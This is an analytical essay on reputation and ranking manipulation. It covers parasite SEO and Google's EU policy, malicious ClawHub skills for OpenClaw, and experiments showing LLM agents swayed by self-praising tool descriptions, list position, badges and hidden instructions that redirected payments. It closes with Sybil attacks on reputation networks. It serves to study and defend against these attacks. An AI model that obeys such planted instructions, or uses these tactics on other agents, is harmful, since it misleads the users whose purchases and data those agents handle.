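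The other rule covers what Google calls site reputation abuse and the search industry calls parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). A site with a good reputation keeps its domain but publishes pages from an outside company, which rank higher than they would on the company's own site. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, gives the examples of a coupon section on a national newspaper's domain and casino reviews under a university's address. Google tightened the rule in November 2024 so that publishers could no longer avoid it by helping to produce the pages. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google also warned that moving the pages to another part of the same domain would not solve the problem and might lead to wider penalties.

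When a trusted site is paid to host another company's content, it is hard to judge from the outside how well the site supervises that content. A newspaper may supervise a partner's product reviews carefully or only collect payment, and the pages can look the same. The site is also free to say what it likes about its partners. In TrustRank's terms, it is a seed site that sells its approval.

### Why a measure stops working, and why Google hid its own

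The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put this in its best-known form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Links illustrate how it happens. In 1996, hardly anybody made a link with search rankings in mind, so a page with a hundred incoming links had probably impressed a good many readers. Suppose that 1,000 pages had that many links and 900 of them were good. Google then makes a high rank valuable, and spammers create another 3,000 pages with a hundred links each. The good pages have not changed, but they now make up only 900 of 4,000. A hundred links used to mean that a page was good nine times out of ten, and now it means this less than a quarter of the time. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

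Link spam also changes how honest people link. In 2005, Google and other search engines introduced "nofollow", a marker for links they should not count. It was meant for blog comments, where spammers were leaving thousands of links. Wikipedia applied it to all its outside links in 2007 to deter spammers. This was sensible for Wikipedia, but it removed many carefully chosen links from the evidence search engines used to rank pages.

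From 2000, a Google browser add-on showed a rough PageRank for any page, on a scale from 0 to 10. Link sellers soon based their prices on this score, which buyers could check before paying. Google let the displayed scores go out of date and withdrew them in 2016, but kept using PageRank internally.

Google doesn't publish how it weighs its ranking signals, because a spammer who knew the weights could work out the cheapest way to gain ten places, as spammers can for the original PageRank using the link-farm formula. Without the weights, a spammer has to experiment, which takes time and money. If a purchased link doesn't help, the buyer can't easily tell whether Google ignored it or never gave such links much weight. Google can also change the weights without warning.

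Even when a search engine keeps its ranking method secret, spammers can work out some of it from where their own pages rank. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina decided that their analysis of link farms would not help spammers, because all the techniques in it were already widely used. Honest site owners are more likely to lack this knowledge, since they don't run hundreds of test sites.

Google's secrecy about its ranking is also a reversal of what its founders wanted. In 1998, Brin and Page complained that commercial secrecy had left search engine technology "largely a black art", and hoped to bring more of it into the open. Internal documentation leaked in May 2024 listed thousands of attributes that Google's systems could store, including one called "siteAuthority", although Google's staff had repeatedly denied that Google scored the authority of whole sites. The documents did not include the weights,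 so they don't prove that Google used this attribute in its ranking. But site owners could not check the denials before the leak, and still can't fully check them.

An agent registry that publishes a reputation score will also have to choose how much of its scoring method to disclose. For example, if a provider of Trust Index scores for the Agent Name Service explains its method in full, it tells dishonest operators as well as honest ones how to raise their scores.

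### The European case against Google's spam policy

In an appendix on advertising, Brin and Page also warned that a search engine could abuse its position by adding a small factor to the scores of "friendly" companies and subtracting one from the scores of competitors. They wrote that this bias would be very hard to detect but could still significantly affect the market. Anyone who suspected it would have to show that a page deserved a higher rank, which even experts find difficult.

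Google has to be able to lower a page's ranking to fight spam, but news publishers complained that it was using this power against a normal part of their business. Many earn money from sponsored sections and from reviews with links to shops, and one decision by a Google reviewer could remove such a section from search almost overnight.

On 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes special duties on the largest online platforms. Its monitoring had indicated that Google was demoting news sites that carried content from commercial partners. Google's anti-spam policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise" their sites, according to the Commission, quoted in JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). The Commission was investigating whether publishers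 were getting fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to Google Search, as the DMA requires. It aimed to finish within a year, according to heise online's *DMA*.

Google called the investigation misguided, but it had reasons to settle. A breach of the DMA can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover (Stanciuc, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, 2026). In May 2026 Google offered changes to its practices, which The Next Web (2026) described as its most direct attempt so far to settle one of its open EU cases. In July the Commission fined Google €460 million in a separate case for favouring its own services in search results, and announced a second fine over its app store at the same time (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The July decision did not concern spam,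 but it makes the warning in the 1998 appendix seem less hypothetical.

Google relented in Europe on 28 August. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual penalties for site reputation abuse stopped affecting searches in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) on 30 August. Google may instead separate the section in question from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. The penalties continue outside the area, so the same page can rank differently depending on where the person searching is.

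Google's policy still exists, and European publishers can still lose the advantage that a section gets from the rest of their site. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier overstated the change when he welcomed "the repeal of this policy", as quoted in Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). The Commission said it would monitor how Google applies the new approach, and it does not appear to have formally closed the case by early December.

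The European arrangement seems fairer to publishers than the old one. Rijo compares demotion to an intervention against a page's rank, and separation to the withdrawal of a subsidy. A newspaper's coupon page can still rank well on its own if it is useful, and a misjudgment by Google does less damage. But separation is a weaker deterrent, for the same reason that ignoring bad links was weaker than penalising them. A publisher who rents out part of its domain to a casino risks little more than the end of the arrangement. Google's complaint that the DMA could keep it from dealing with real threats to search quality is therefore not just self-interest, though Google has not published figures showing how much worse European results have become.

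Publishers also gained a way to appeal. A site owner can ask Google to reconsider a penalty, and eligible sites can then go to mediation. Even so, a publisher is in a weaker position than a certificate authority facing removal from a browser. When Google removed Symantec, outsiders could look up the disputed certificates in public logs and judge for themselves. A demoted publisher can see the penalty notice and its loss of visitors, but not the signals behind its rank or how Google treats comparable sites. Getting the policy changed took a regulator with the legal power to demand internal documents and impose fines.

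## Skill stores and simulated markets: rankings that agents read

AI agents also choose from ranked lists, and attackers were abusing at least one, the skill store for OpenClaw, within three months of OpenClaw's release. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run as a personal assistant. The software engineer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, then briefly called it Moltbot. Users extend it with "skills", small packages of instructions and code, which they or their agents can get from a public store called ClawHub. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a skill has all the agent's own powers. A malicious skill can therefore reach the same files, passwords and accounts as the agent.

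### A false download count on ClawHub

In early 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly built a skill with a hidden but harmless payload that only reported that someone had run it. He used bots to raise its download count above 4,000, making it the most downloaded skill in the store, according to ClawSouls, a blog on agent security. Within eight hours, 16 developers in seven countries had run it. 404 Media covered the demonstration in *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

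*Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, also reports a flaw in the counter that let anyone raise any skill's count without limit, bypassing the store's checks on ordinary downloads. The owner of a link farm had to create and host pages, but here a spammer only had to change a number. Even an accurate count would have been weak evidence that a skill was safe or did its job, because it shows only that people downloaded it.

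False popularity doesn't always influence people. Researchers bought stars, a sign of approval, for new Python packages on the code-hosting site GitHub and found little effect on downloads. O'Reilly's false count may have worked better because it also put the skill at the top of a list.

Real attackers were using the store at about the same time. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. SC Media reported that 335 of them seemed to belong to a single campaign. By 16 February, the store had more than 10,700 skills, 824 of them malicious, according to an update to Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026). The share had fallen to just under 8%, but the newer malicious skills included fake security scanners.

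Other counts differ, partly because the firms examined different sets of skills. Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* attributes its higher total to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677 packages. It also says that any GitHub account more than a week old could publish. A banned attacker could therefore return with another account after waiting at most a week.

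ClawHub responded by scanning skills with ClawScan and VirusTotal, a service that checks files for known malware. It also let users report suspicious skills. Unit 42 examined the store between February and May and still found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. Two of them stole data from Macs, and another was built to evade both scanners. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. Five is far fewer than the earlier 824, but it includes only the skills that Unit 42 noticed.

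### Choosing a tool by its description

The people who ran O'Reilly's skill were developers, so his demonstration doesn't show how an agent would have chosen. Several groups of researchers have tested this directly. When a language model chooses a tool, it typically sees the tool's name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts, all written by the tool's author. Search engines in 1997 were in much the same position, because they judged pages by words that their authors had chosen.

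In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 258 tasks from a public benchmark that each needed one tool. For each task, they added a second tool that worked identically but had an edited description, and they tested the tools in both orders. One edit added a sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that agents should use it whenever possible. With this edit, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78% of tests and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. Combining several edits raised the ratio to 12 to 1. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were similar.

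The effects of milder claims depended more on the model. Calling a tool "actively maintained" gave it an advantage of 4.3 to 1 with GPT-4.1 but only 1.8 to 1 with Qwen. A claim that over 100,000 users trusted the tool helped somewhat with GPT-4.1 and hardly at all with Qwen.

The order of the tools mattered even without any edits. Given two tools with the same description, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80% of tests and the second in 14%. Qwen never used the second correctly.

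*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) reports similar tests, run in August and September 2026, on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, all five models picked the first in 92% to 100% of trials. The models also used tools more when the descriptions explained the inputs, which is a more reasonable preference than favoring tools whose descriptions praise them.

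The tools' input fields had the biggest effects. When the researchers renamed the address field in one of two email tools from "to" to "recipient_id", the models chose that tool in at most 10% of trials. When the field was named "receiver" instead, they chose it in 35% to 51%. The models may have taken "recipient_id" to mean an account number, which the user had not supplied. In another test, the user asked to copy someone in on an email and only one tool could do so. All five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second.

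The models therefore tend to choose by list order when they detect no important difference between the tools. This may do the user little harm if the tools really are equally good, but it can decide which developer gets nearly all the business. Developers therefore have a strong reason to compete for first place.

### What a badge or a tenth of a star is worth

Shopping experiments have measured the value of such advantages. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges in 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories. The buyers were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

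To separate the effects, the researchers gave each product *j* a score, *U*ⱼ, that depended on all these features, and assumed that the model chose it with probability

exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)].

A badge that adds β to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4 and the shop's "Overall Pick" badge, β was 1.06, so the odds rose by a factor of about 2.9. A product that Claude would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. The badge raises those odds to 2.9 to 9, or a share of about 24%. The same badge raised a 10% share to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label slightly lowered the share with all three models.

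All three models favoured the top row, but each preferred different columns. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row increased its sales to Claude fivefold. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

The results on endorsements and ratings matter more for a trust registry. An "Overall Pick" badge resembles a registry's trust level because the operator of the list awards it. An extra 0.1 on a product's star rating let the seller charge about a quarter more with Gemini, a third more with Claude and two thirds more with GPT-4.1 without losing sales. If agents respond to reputation scores in the same way, even a slightly inflated score could be very profitable.

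A seller's own claims can also raise the price a model will accept. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered models two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, couldn't verify that over 10,000 customers had chosen a pair of headphones, but the claim offset a price increase of about 13%, or $17 on a $130 pair. An equally unverifiable recommendation from unnamed "audio experts" offset almost 20%, although a recommendation from the same experts did little for a coffee machine.

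With Claude Sonnet, the two claims offset less than 2% each, so a seller would gain much less by making them to Claude. This doesn't prove that Claude gave the claims less weight, because a model that is very sensitive to price will stop choosing even a product it favours after a small price increase.

### The first offer

In the experiments so far, the model saw all the options at once. When agents negotiate, offers arrive one at a time. Microsoft researchers studied this in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents (Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*). A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves two particular dishes and has outdoor seating. It searches a directory, questions some of the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one. The customer's benefit is

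value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. An agent that buys the wrong meal therefore leaves its customer worse off by the full price.

A business's position in the search results hardly mattered to the stronger models, but the order in which offers arrived mattered a great deal. Agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business may therefore gain more by replying faster than by improving what it sells.

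These agents probably missed better offers by accepting the first one they received. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total customer benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers could then arrive first.

The researchers also let some businesses manipulate their descriptions with fake credentials, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors or hidden instructions to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable. Hidden instructions often redirected all of these models' payments to the dishonest business.

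### Have newer models improved?

More capable models seem better at resisting crude manipulation and at choosing between options that really differ. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels, varying prices and some other details from one task to the next. Five models, all small or weak, picked whichever hotel came first at least 88% of the time. The stronger models chose mainly on price and quality.

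The preference for the first of several similar options has not clearly shrunk. The newer models that Li and colleagues tested relied on order at least as heavily as GPT-4.1 had, but the researchers had turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning. The tasks also differed from those in the 2025 experiment, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

There is less evidence on first offers. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that the opening offer in a simulated trading market still influenced agents on the other side before those agents had made any offers. This is a weaker effect than accepting the first offer. Nobody appears to have repeated the Magentic Marketplace experiment with the strongest models of late 2026.

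Training can probably reduce the problem. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent facing three buyers who all opened with bids of about $10. Before training, the agent pursued the first buyer, who had bid slightly more than the others, and never learned that the third could pay up to $40. After trial-and-error training, it tested all three buyers before settling on one. This is a single example, but it suggests that agents can learn not to accept the first good-looking offer.

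### Many agents, one weakness

Link spammers had to fool a ranking system whose weights Google kept secret. A seller who wants to influence an agent can often rent the model behind it and test a description as often as necessary before publishing it. If the model's weights are public, sellers can run these tests on their own computers, where nobody will notice.

Suppose that a misleading description has a one in ten chance of fooling a reader. If 1,000 people read it and judge independently, it will fool about 100 of them. If 1,000 agents use the same model with similar instructions, it may fool nearly all of them or nearly none. A seller who can test descriptions first will publish one that works. (The numbers are invented, and real agents also differ in their users' requests and in the other options they see.)

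Allouah and colleagues show that this can take little effort. They gave a second model every product's sales, then had it rewrite one product's description and told it not to invent features. A single rewrite raised the product's market share by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was the buyer. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but the best one raised market share by almost 24 points. A seller could keep trying rewrites until one worked.

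*ToolFlood* (2026) notes that attacks on tool selection tuned to one model often work less well on another. An agent could therefore get some protection by asking a different model to check its choice. But models from different makers can share weaknesses if they learned from similar data. Faghih and colleagues found that several open models with overlapping origins preferred tools with usage examples. They also found that the sentence claiming a tool was the most effective worked on all ten models they tested.

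Models from the same company can also differ widely. In Kireyev's hotel experiment, GPT-5.4 valued an extra point on a ten-point review scale at $107 a night, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, valued it at $500. To work out how many of its users shared a weakness, a registry would therefore need to know which version of a model each of them used.

The model's maker can fix a weakness for many agents at once, much as Google could change its ranking for every search, but the maker can also introduce a new weakness by accident. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to its official release, the model's preference in the mock shop switched from the bottom row to the top. Sellers gained or lost sales even though no products had changed.

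Agents also leave less time to correct a false ranking. Google demoted J. C. Penney within hours, but in that time agents that search for tools automatically could install a malicious one many times without a person seeing the ranking.

### Agents can check more, but often don't

Agents can examine far more evidence for each decision than human readers can. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov audited ClawHub with the help of his own OpenClaw agent. Few people would read the code of a calendar skill before installing it, let alone compare it with thousands of others, but an agent could do much of this in the background. It could also look for complaints about a supplier and ask ten competitors for quotes.

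Agents may not do this without being told to. Most models in the Magentic Marketplace contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not make better purchases as a result. More evidence is of limited use if it all comes from sellers who want the agent's business.

Faghih and colleagues therefore doubt that making models less sensitive to wording will be enough. They suggest giving agents records of how each tool has actually behaved, gathered from other agents and combined by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. Such a system would essentially be a trust registry with reputation scores.

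Such records would be harder for a seller to control than a description, but they don't necessarily keep sellers honest. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which GPT-4o agents played both buyers and sellers. Each seller chose a product's real quality and its advertised quality, and buyers learned the real quality only after paying. Buyers could then leave a thumbs up or down for later buyers to see. The sellers still advertised poor goods as good ones when ratings were the only check on them. They deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a deposit that a cheated buyer could collect.

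## Sybil attacks on reputation networks

Records of how agents have behaved are only useful if the parties supplying them are really separate. Peer-to-peer networks, whose members deal with one another directly instead of through a central server, faced this problem in the early 2000s. Members of file-sharing networks knew each other only by username, and some shared viruses or broken files. Researchers hoped members could police the networks by pooling ratings of one another, but a member with a thousand usernames could supply a thousand ratings.

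### Why strangers can't prove that they are separate

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers a computer that knows other computers only through the messages they send. The computer has three ways to find out whether two names belong to different parties: it can ask a trusted agency, test the names itself, or rely on members it has already accepted. The paper shows that the last two methods are unreliable without the agency.

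A computer can verify that two names belong to separate parties only by asking for something that one party could not do alone. For example, it can send each name a different puzzle at the same time, each requiring a minute of calculation, and accept only the names whose answers arrive in time. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the honest member with the least computing power. An attacker with 500 times that member's power can answer for 500 names, and a harder puzzle would exclude honest members before it excluded the attacker.

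The computer must also test all the names at the same time. If it tests them at different times, the attacker can use one machine to pass the test for any number of names. Storage is a partial exception. The computer can give each name a large file to store and keep asking for random pieces of it, so the attacker can never free the space for another name, but honest members can't free the space either.

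Relying on existing members to admit new ones makes a network more vulnerable. If a network admits anyone whom three members recommend, an attacker who passes the puzzle test three times gets three identities and can use them to recommend as many others as they like.

Even an attacker with the weakest computer in the network can get many names admitted if members run their tests at different times. The attacker can divide 3,000 honest members into 1,000 groups of three and use the same computer to present a different name to each group. Each name then has recommendations from three honest members, so the network admits all 1,000.

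A network can rule out Sybil attacks only if all members have nearly equal resources, they all test every name at once, and the number of recommendations required exceeds the number of attackers in the whole system. Douceur thought these conditions were unrealistic for a large network, and they are even less realistic now that anyone can rent a thousand servers for an hour.

The argument allows that creating false names can take effort or money. Requiring a puzzle or a fee for each name may deter an attacker who has little to gain, if the puzzle is hard enough or the fee high enough. But a relying party that sees a thousand names that met the requirement still can't tell whether they belong to a thousand parties or to one with ample resources.

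Douceur also pointed out that some networks implicitly depend on a central authority. A network that identifies members by internet address relies on the organisations that allocate addresses, and a change in how they do so can weaken the network's defences. The Agent Name Service similarly relies on the domain name system. That system protects well against impersonation because each domain has only one owner at a time, but its protection against Sybil attacks is weak because one owner can hold many domains.

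### Who pays when names are cheap

Someone who can get a new name for free can also abandon an old one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how this affects cooperation. Members of a large group meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything.

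Everyone can cooperate when names are permanent and records are public. A player who cheats earns 2 instead of 1 in that round, but the next partner sees the record and cheats in return. If new names are free, the cheater can come back as a newcomer. If the group cooperates with newcomers, a player can cheat under a new name in every round and earn 2 each time.

The group can prevent this by having established members cheat newcomers, who must accept it for one round before they count as established themselves. A newcomer loses 1 in that round, where an established member would gain 1, so changing names leaves a member 2 worse off. Cheating brings in only an extra 1, so it no longer benefits anyone who is likely to still be there for the next round.

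Honest newcomers also have to accept worse treatment at first, because nobody can tell them apart from cheaters returning under new identities. Established members gain only part of what newcomers lose. Two cooperating members gain a total of 2, while an established member and a newcomer gain a total of only 1.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other convention can do substantially better in a large group if a few members are malicious or people occasionally make honest mistakes. For example, members could agree to trust newcomers until anybody cheated and then stop cooperating for good, but a single mistake, such as pressing the wrong key, would end all cooperation.

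In one online support group, a girl who called herself Kim and said she was 15 spent months deceiving about 400 parents of premature babies. Afterwards the members agreed to let a coordinator check that each of them had a premature baby, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

An entry fee allows a group to trust newcomers, but it keeps out people who would gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single anonymous certificate for each community, which they could not replace after misbehaving. The issuer must recognise anyone who has already had a certificate, which requires the trusted agency that Douceur left out. Several proof-of-personhood schemes now try to fill that role.

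### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed a way to combine members' ratings into one score for each member, or peer. Each peer *i* keeps a count, *s*ᵢⱼ, of its satisfactory downloads from peer *j* minus the unsatisfactory ones. It then divides its trust among the peers with positive counts:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0).

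The shares each peer assigns add up to 1, so a dishonest peer can't gain influence by reporting a million good downloads from a friend. The drawback is that a stranger and a known cheat both get a share of zero.

A peer's overall score, *t*ᵢ, depends on the shares that others give it, weighted by their own scores:

*t*ᵢ = (1 − *a*)(*c*₁ᵢ*t*₁ + *c*₂ᵢ*t*₂ + … + *c*ₙᵢ*t*ₙ) + *ap*ᵢ.

Here *p*ᵢ is an equal share for each of a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and zero for everyone else. The constant *a* sets how much of the total score goes directly to these peers. TrustRank later applied essentially the same method to web pages, with a seed set in place of the pre-trusted peers. As with PageRank, computers repeat the calculation until the scores settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers.

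Peers could lie about their own scores, so several other peers calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote. Peers choose whom to download from at random, with probability proportional to the scores. When they always chose the highest scorer instead, one peer ended up handling almost every download it was able to serve. Kamvar and colleagues reserved 10% of downloads for peers with a score of zero, so that newcomers could build a reputation.

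The main simulation had 63 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, and 42 malicious peers that supplied only bad files and recommended one another. About 87% of downloads were bad when peers chose sources at random, compared with about 10% with EigenTrust. Part of that 10% came from honest peers, who supplied a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

EigenTrust also did well when 70% of the peers were malicious, but this result assumed that the scores were calculated correctly. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged that a group of more than 40% of the peers could sway the majority votes, though they thought such a large group was unlikely without a Sybil attack.

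Malicious peers did better when they behaved well some of the time. With 20 malicious peers and 53 honest ones, 28% of downloads were bad when the malicious peers supplied good files half the time. In another test, some malicious peers acted as spies, supplying only good files and passing all the trust they earned to accomplices who supplied bad ones. For 500 good uploads, the group got about 5,000 bad files downloaded, compared with about 2,500 for the same number of good uploads without spies. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of using spies, because the test with spies had 40 malicious peers instead of 20.

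EigenTrust sets aside 10% of downloads for unknown peers, which leaves it open to Sybil attacks. An attacker can create thousands of names, use each to supply one bad file and then discard it. Because these names far outnumber honest newcomers, they can take nearly all of the reserved downloads, and the honest newcomers are rarely chosen. Kamvar and colleagues proposed making new members solve a puzzle meant to be too hard for computers, such as reading distorted text. This is little use for AI agents, which are software themselves and can often solve such puzzles.

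### Four parties and any number of fakes

In 2005, Friedman and Alice Cheng proved that no symmetric reputation function can stop an attacker from using extra names to catch up with somebody who ranked higher. A function is symmetric if it treats all participants alike, so that renaming them doesn't change their scores. PageRank is symmetric.

For example, in a small network, Ann, Bob and Carol are honest, and Mallory is the attacker. Ann reports five good dealings with Bob and one with Carol. Bob reports two with Mallory, and Mallory reports two with Carol. If a registry adds up the good dealings reported with each party, Bob scores 5, Carol 3, Mallory 2 and Ann 0.

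Mallory now creates four new names, Ann 2, Bob 2, Carol 2 and Mallory 2, and has them file the same reports about one another as the originals did. Bob 2 scores 5, the same as Bob. Any symmetric function would also give the two equal scores, because swapping everyone in the real network with their copy would leave the pattern of reports unchanged. A newcomer who wants the best supplier now has an even chance of choosing Mallory's copy.

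The newcomer might notice two separate groups and suspect that one is fake, but the reports don't show which. In the lecture slides *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) adds that the theorem holds even if the attacker can create only one extra name.

Unlike the registry, Ann knows that she is real, so she can score the others from her own position. One method, called maximum flow, treats each report as a pipe whose width is the number of good dealings. A party's score is the amount of water that could flow to it from Ann. Bob scores 5. Mallory scores 2, because all the water has to pass through Bob's report. Carol scores 3, with 1 arriving directly from Ann and 2 through Bob and Mallory.

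The copies score zero because no pipe leads from Ann to them. Mallory could connect them by reporting 1,000 good dealings with each, but the pipe from Bob to Mallory still carries only 2, so neither Mallory nor any copy can score more than 2.

However, Mallory can have a hundred fake names that each score 2. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues stress in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that limiting each name's score does not limit the total. If Ann gives every party a trial order in proportion to its score, two honest dealings with Bob could earn Mallory orders worth 200. Ann would be safer with one shared limit for everybody she knows only through Mallory.

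Stannat and colleagues write that an attacker can't improve its rank under maximum flow either, but Loiseau writes in a set of slides that it can. The example supports Loiseau. If Mallory withdraws the report about Carol, Carol's score falls from 3 to 1 and Mallory moves ahead of her. PathRank, another method Loiseau lists, also prevents this. It ranks parties by the length of the shortest path from Ann, counting stronger trust as a shorter step. Anyone whose shortest path runs through Mallory is already further away than Mallory, so Mallory gains no places by cutting them off.

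EigenTrust isn't symmetric, because it singles out the pre-trusted peers, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Mallory's copies would score zero under EigenTrust too. But scoring from a particular viewpoint doesn't always prevent Sybil attacks. Stannat and colleagues cite personalised PageRank, which uses much the same formula with one participant as the starting point. An attacker who has earned some trust can add a single fake name and pass the trust back and forth between the two. With *a* = 0.15, this could multiply the attacker's score by up to about 3.6.

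Scoring from a particular viewpoint also has a drawback, because it leaves no single public score that anyone can look up. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for markets in which AI agents buy services, applies maximum flow to payments. It starts from providers that a buyer has already paid, finds other buyers who paid the same providers, and looks at whom else they paid. No unfamiliar provider can score more than the buyer has spent with the providers it knows. An attacker can't change that limit, but several good providers may all reach it and tie. The limit is zero for a buyer that has never paid anyone, so the method doesn't help the agents that most need a recommendation.

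### Looking for fakes in a social graph

Another approach is to look for Sybils by their connections. An attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to one another, but has to persuade real people to accept links from them. If few do, the fake accounts form a large region of the network with only a handful of links to the honest accounts.

Haifeng Yu and colleagues designed SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008) for networks in which few friendships link honest people to fake accounts. A participant sends out random walks, which follow one randomly chosen friendship after another, and accepts a stranger if the stranger's walks meet its own in the way the protocol requires. Walks that start among honest people seldom reach the fake accounts because so few links lead there. In a network of a million members, SybilGuard accepted roughly 2,000 fake accounts for each link between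 honest and fake accounts, and SybilLimit accepted about 10.

These methods assume that honest members are well connected to one another. Bimal Viswanath and colleagues examined this assumption in 2010 by comparing SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar schemes on real and artificial networks. They found that all four in effect ranked members by how closely they were tied to the participant doing the checking. But people form communities, such as a university department or a town, and have fewer links outside their community than inside it. As a result, honest members of a distant community look much like Sybils, and an attacker who befriends a few people close to the checker looks honest.

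*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes later research by Grant Schoenebeck and colleagues, which showed that an attacker can defeat such methods more easily by working at the edge of the network, where even honest members have few links.

The other assumption, that real people rarely accept links from fake accounts, held up poorly on Renren, then one of China's largest social networks. Zhi Yang and colleagues used accounts that the company had already identified as fake to build a detector, which caught more than 100,000 others. In 2011 they published an analysis of these and another 560,000 that Renren had caught. Real users had accepted about a quarter of the fake accounts' friend requests. Most of the fake accounts had no links to one another, and most of the links that did exist seemed accidental, so the fake accounts did not form a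 separate region that a random walk would rarely enter.

Renren's fake accounts could be detected by their behaviour, such as sending friend requests much faster than ordinary users and having more of them refused. A registry could look for similar signs, such as hundreds of agents that register within an hour and then review the same supplier. A graph of agents' contacts would probably be less useful, because agents routinely deal with strangers.

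### Tor

Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, shows what Sybils with resources can do. It sends each user's traffic through three volunteer-run relays. Anyone who controls both the first and the last can work out who is visiting what by comparing the timing of the traffic. Anyone can set up a relay, but a small group of servers called directory authorities determine which relays are listed, and users' software is more likely to choose those with more capacity.

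On 30 January 2014, somebody added about 115 fast relays to the Tor network. They made up about 6.4% of the capacity for guards, the relays through which users enter. The Tor Project's scanner reported the new relays as they joined, but the developers decided that they were too small a part of the network to be a concern. The attacker used them for five months to try to identify people who ran or visited Tor's hidden sites, until the Tor Project removed them on 4 July.

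That December, a group of hackers added more than 3,000 relays in a very public attack. These made up less than 1% of the network's capacity, because Tor sends little traffic to new relays until it has measured them. The earlier group of relays had been far more dangerous, though it was less than one twenty-fifth the size.

Weighting relays by capacity therefore protected Tor from an impatient attacker with many identities, but not from one willing to pay for fast servers. In May 2020, a single operator ran about 380 exit relays, the last relays that traffic passes through before leaving Tor, with almost a quarter of all exit capacity. The operator used them to strip the encryption from some visits to cryptocurrency sites and redirect payments. The directory authorities could remove relays once they knew that the same operator ran them, but had no reliable way to find this out.

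### Moltbook

An agent on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, needed neither the server nor the connection that a Tor relay requires. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop in a program because the site did not limit the rate of registrations. This helps explain why the site had an average of 88 agents per human owner, although the average doesn't show how many the busiest owners had.

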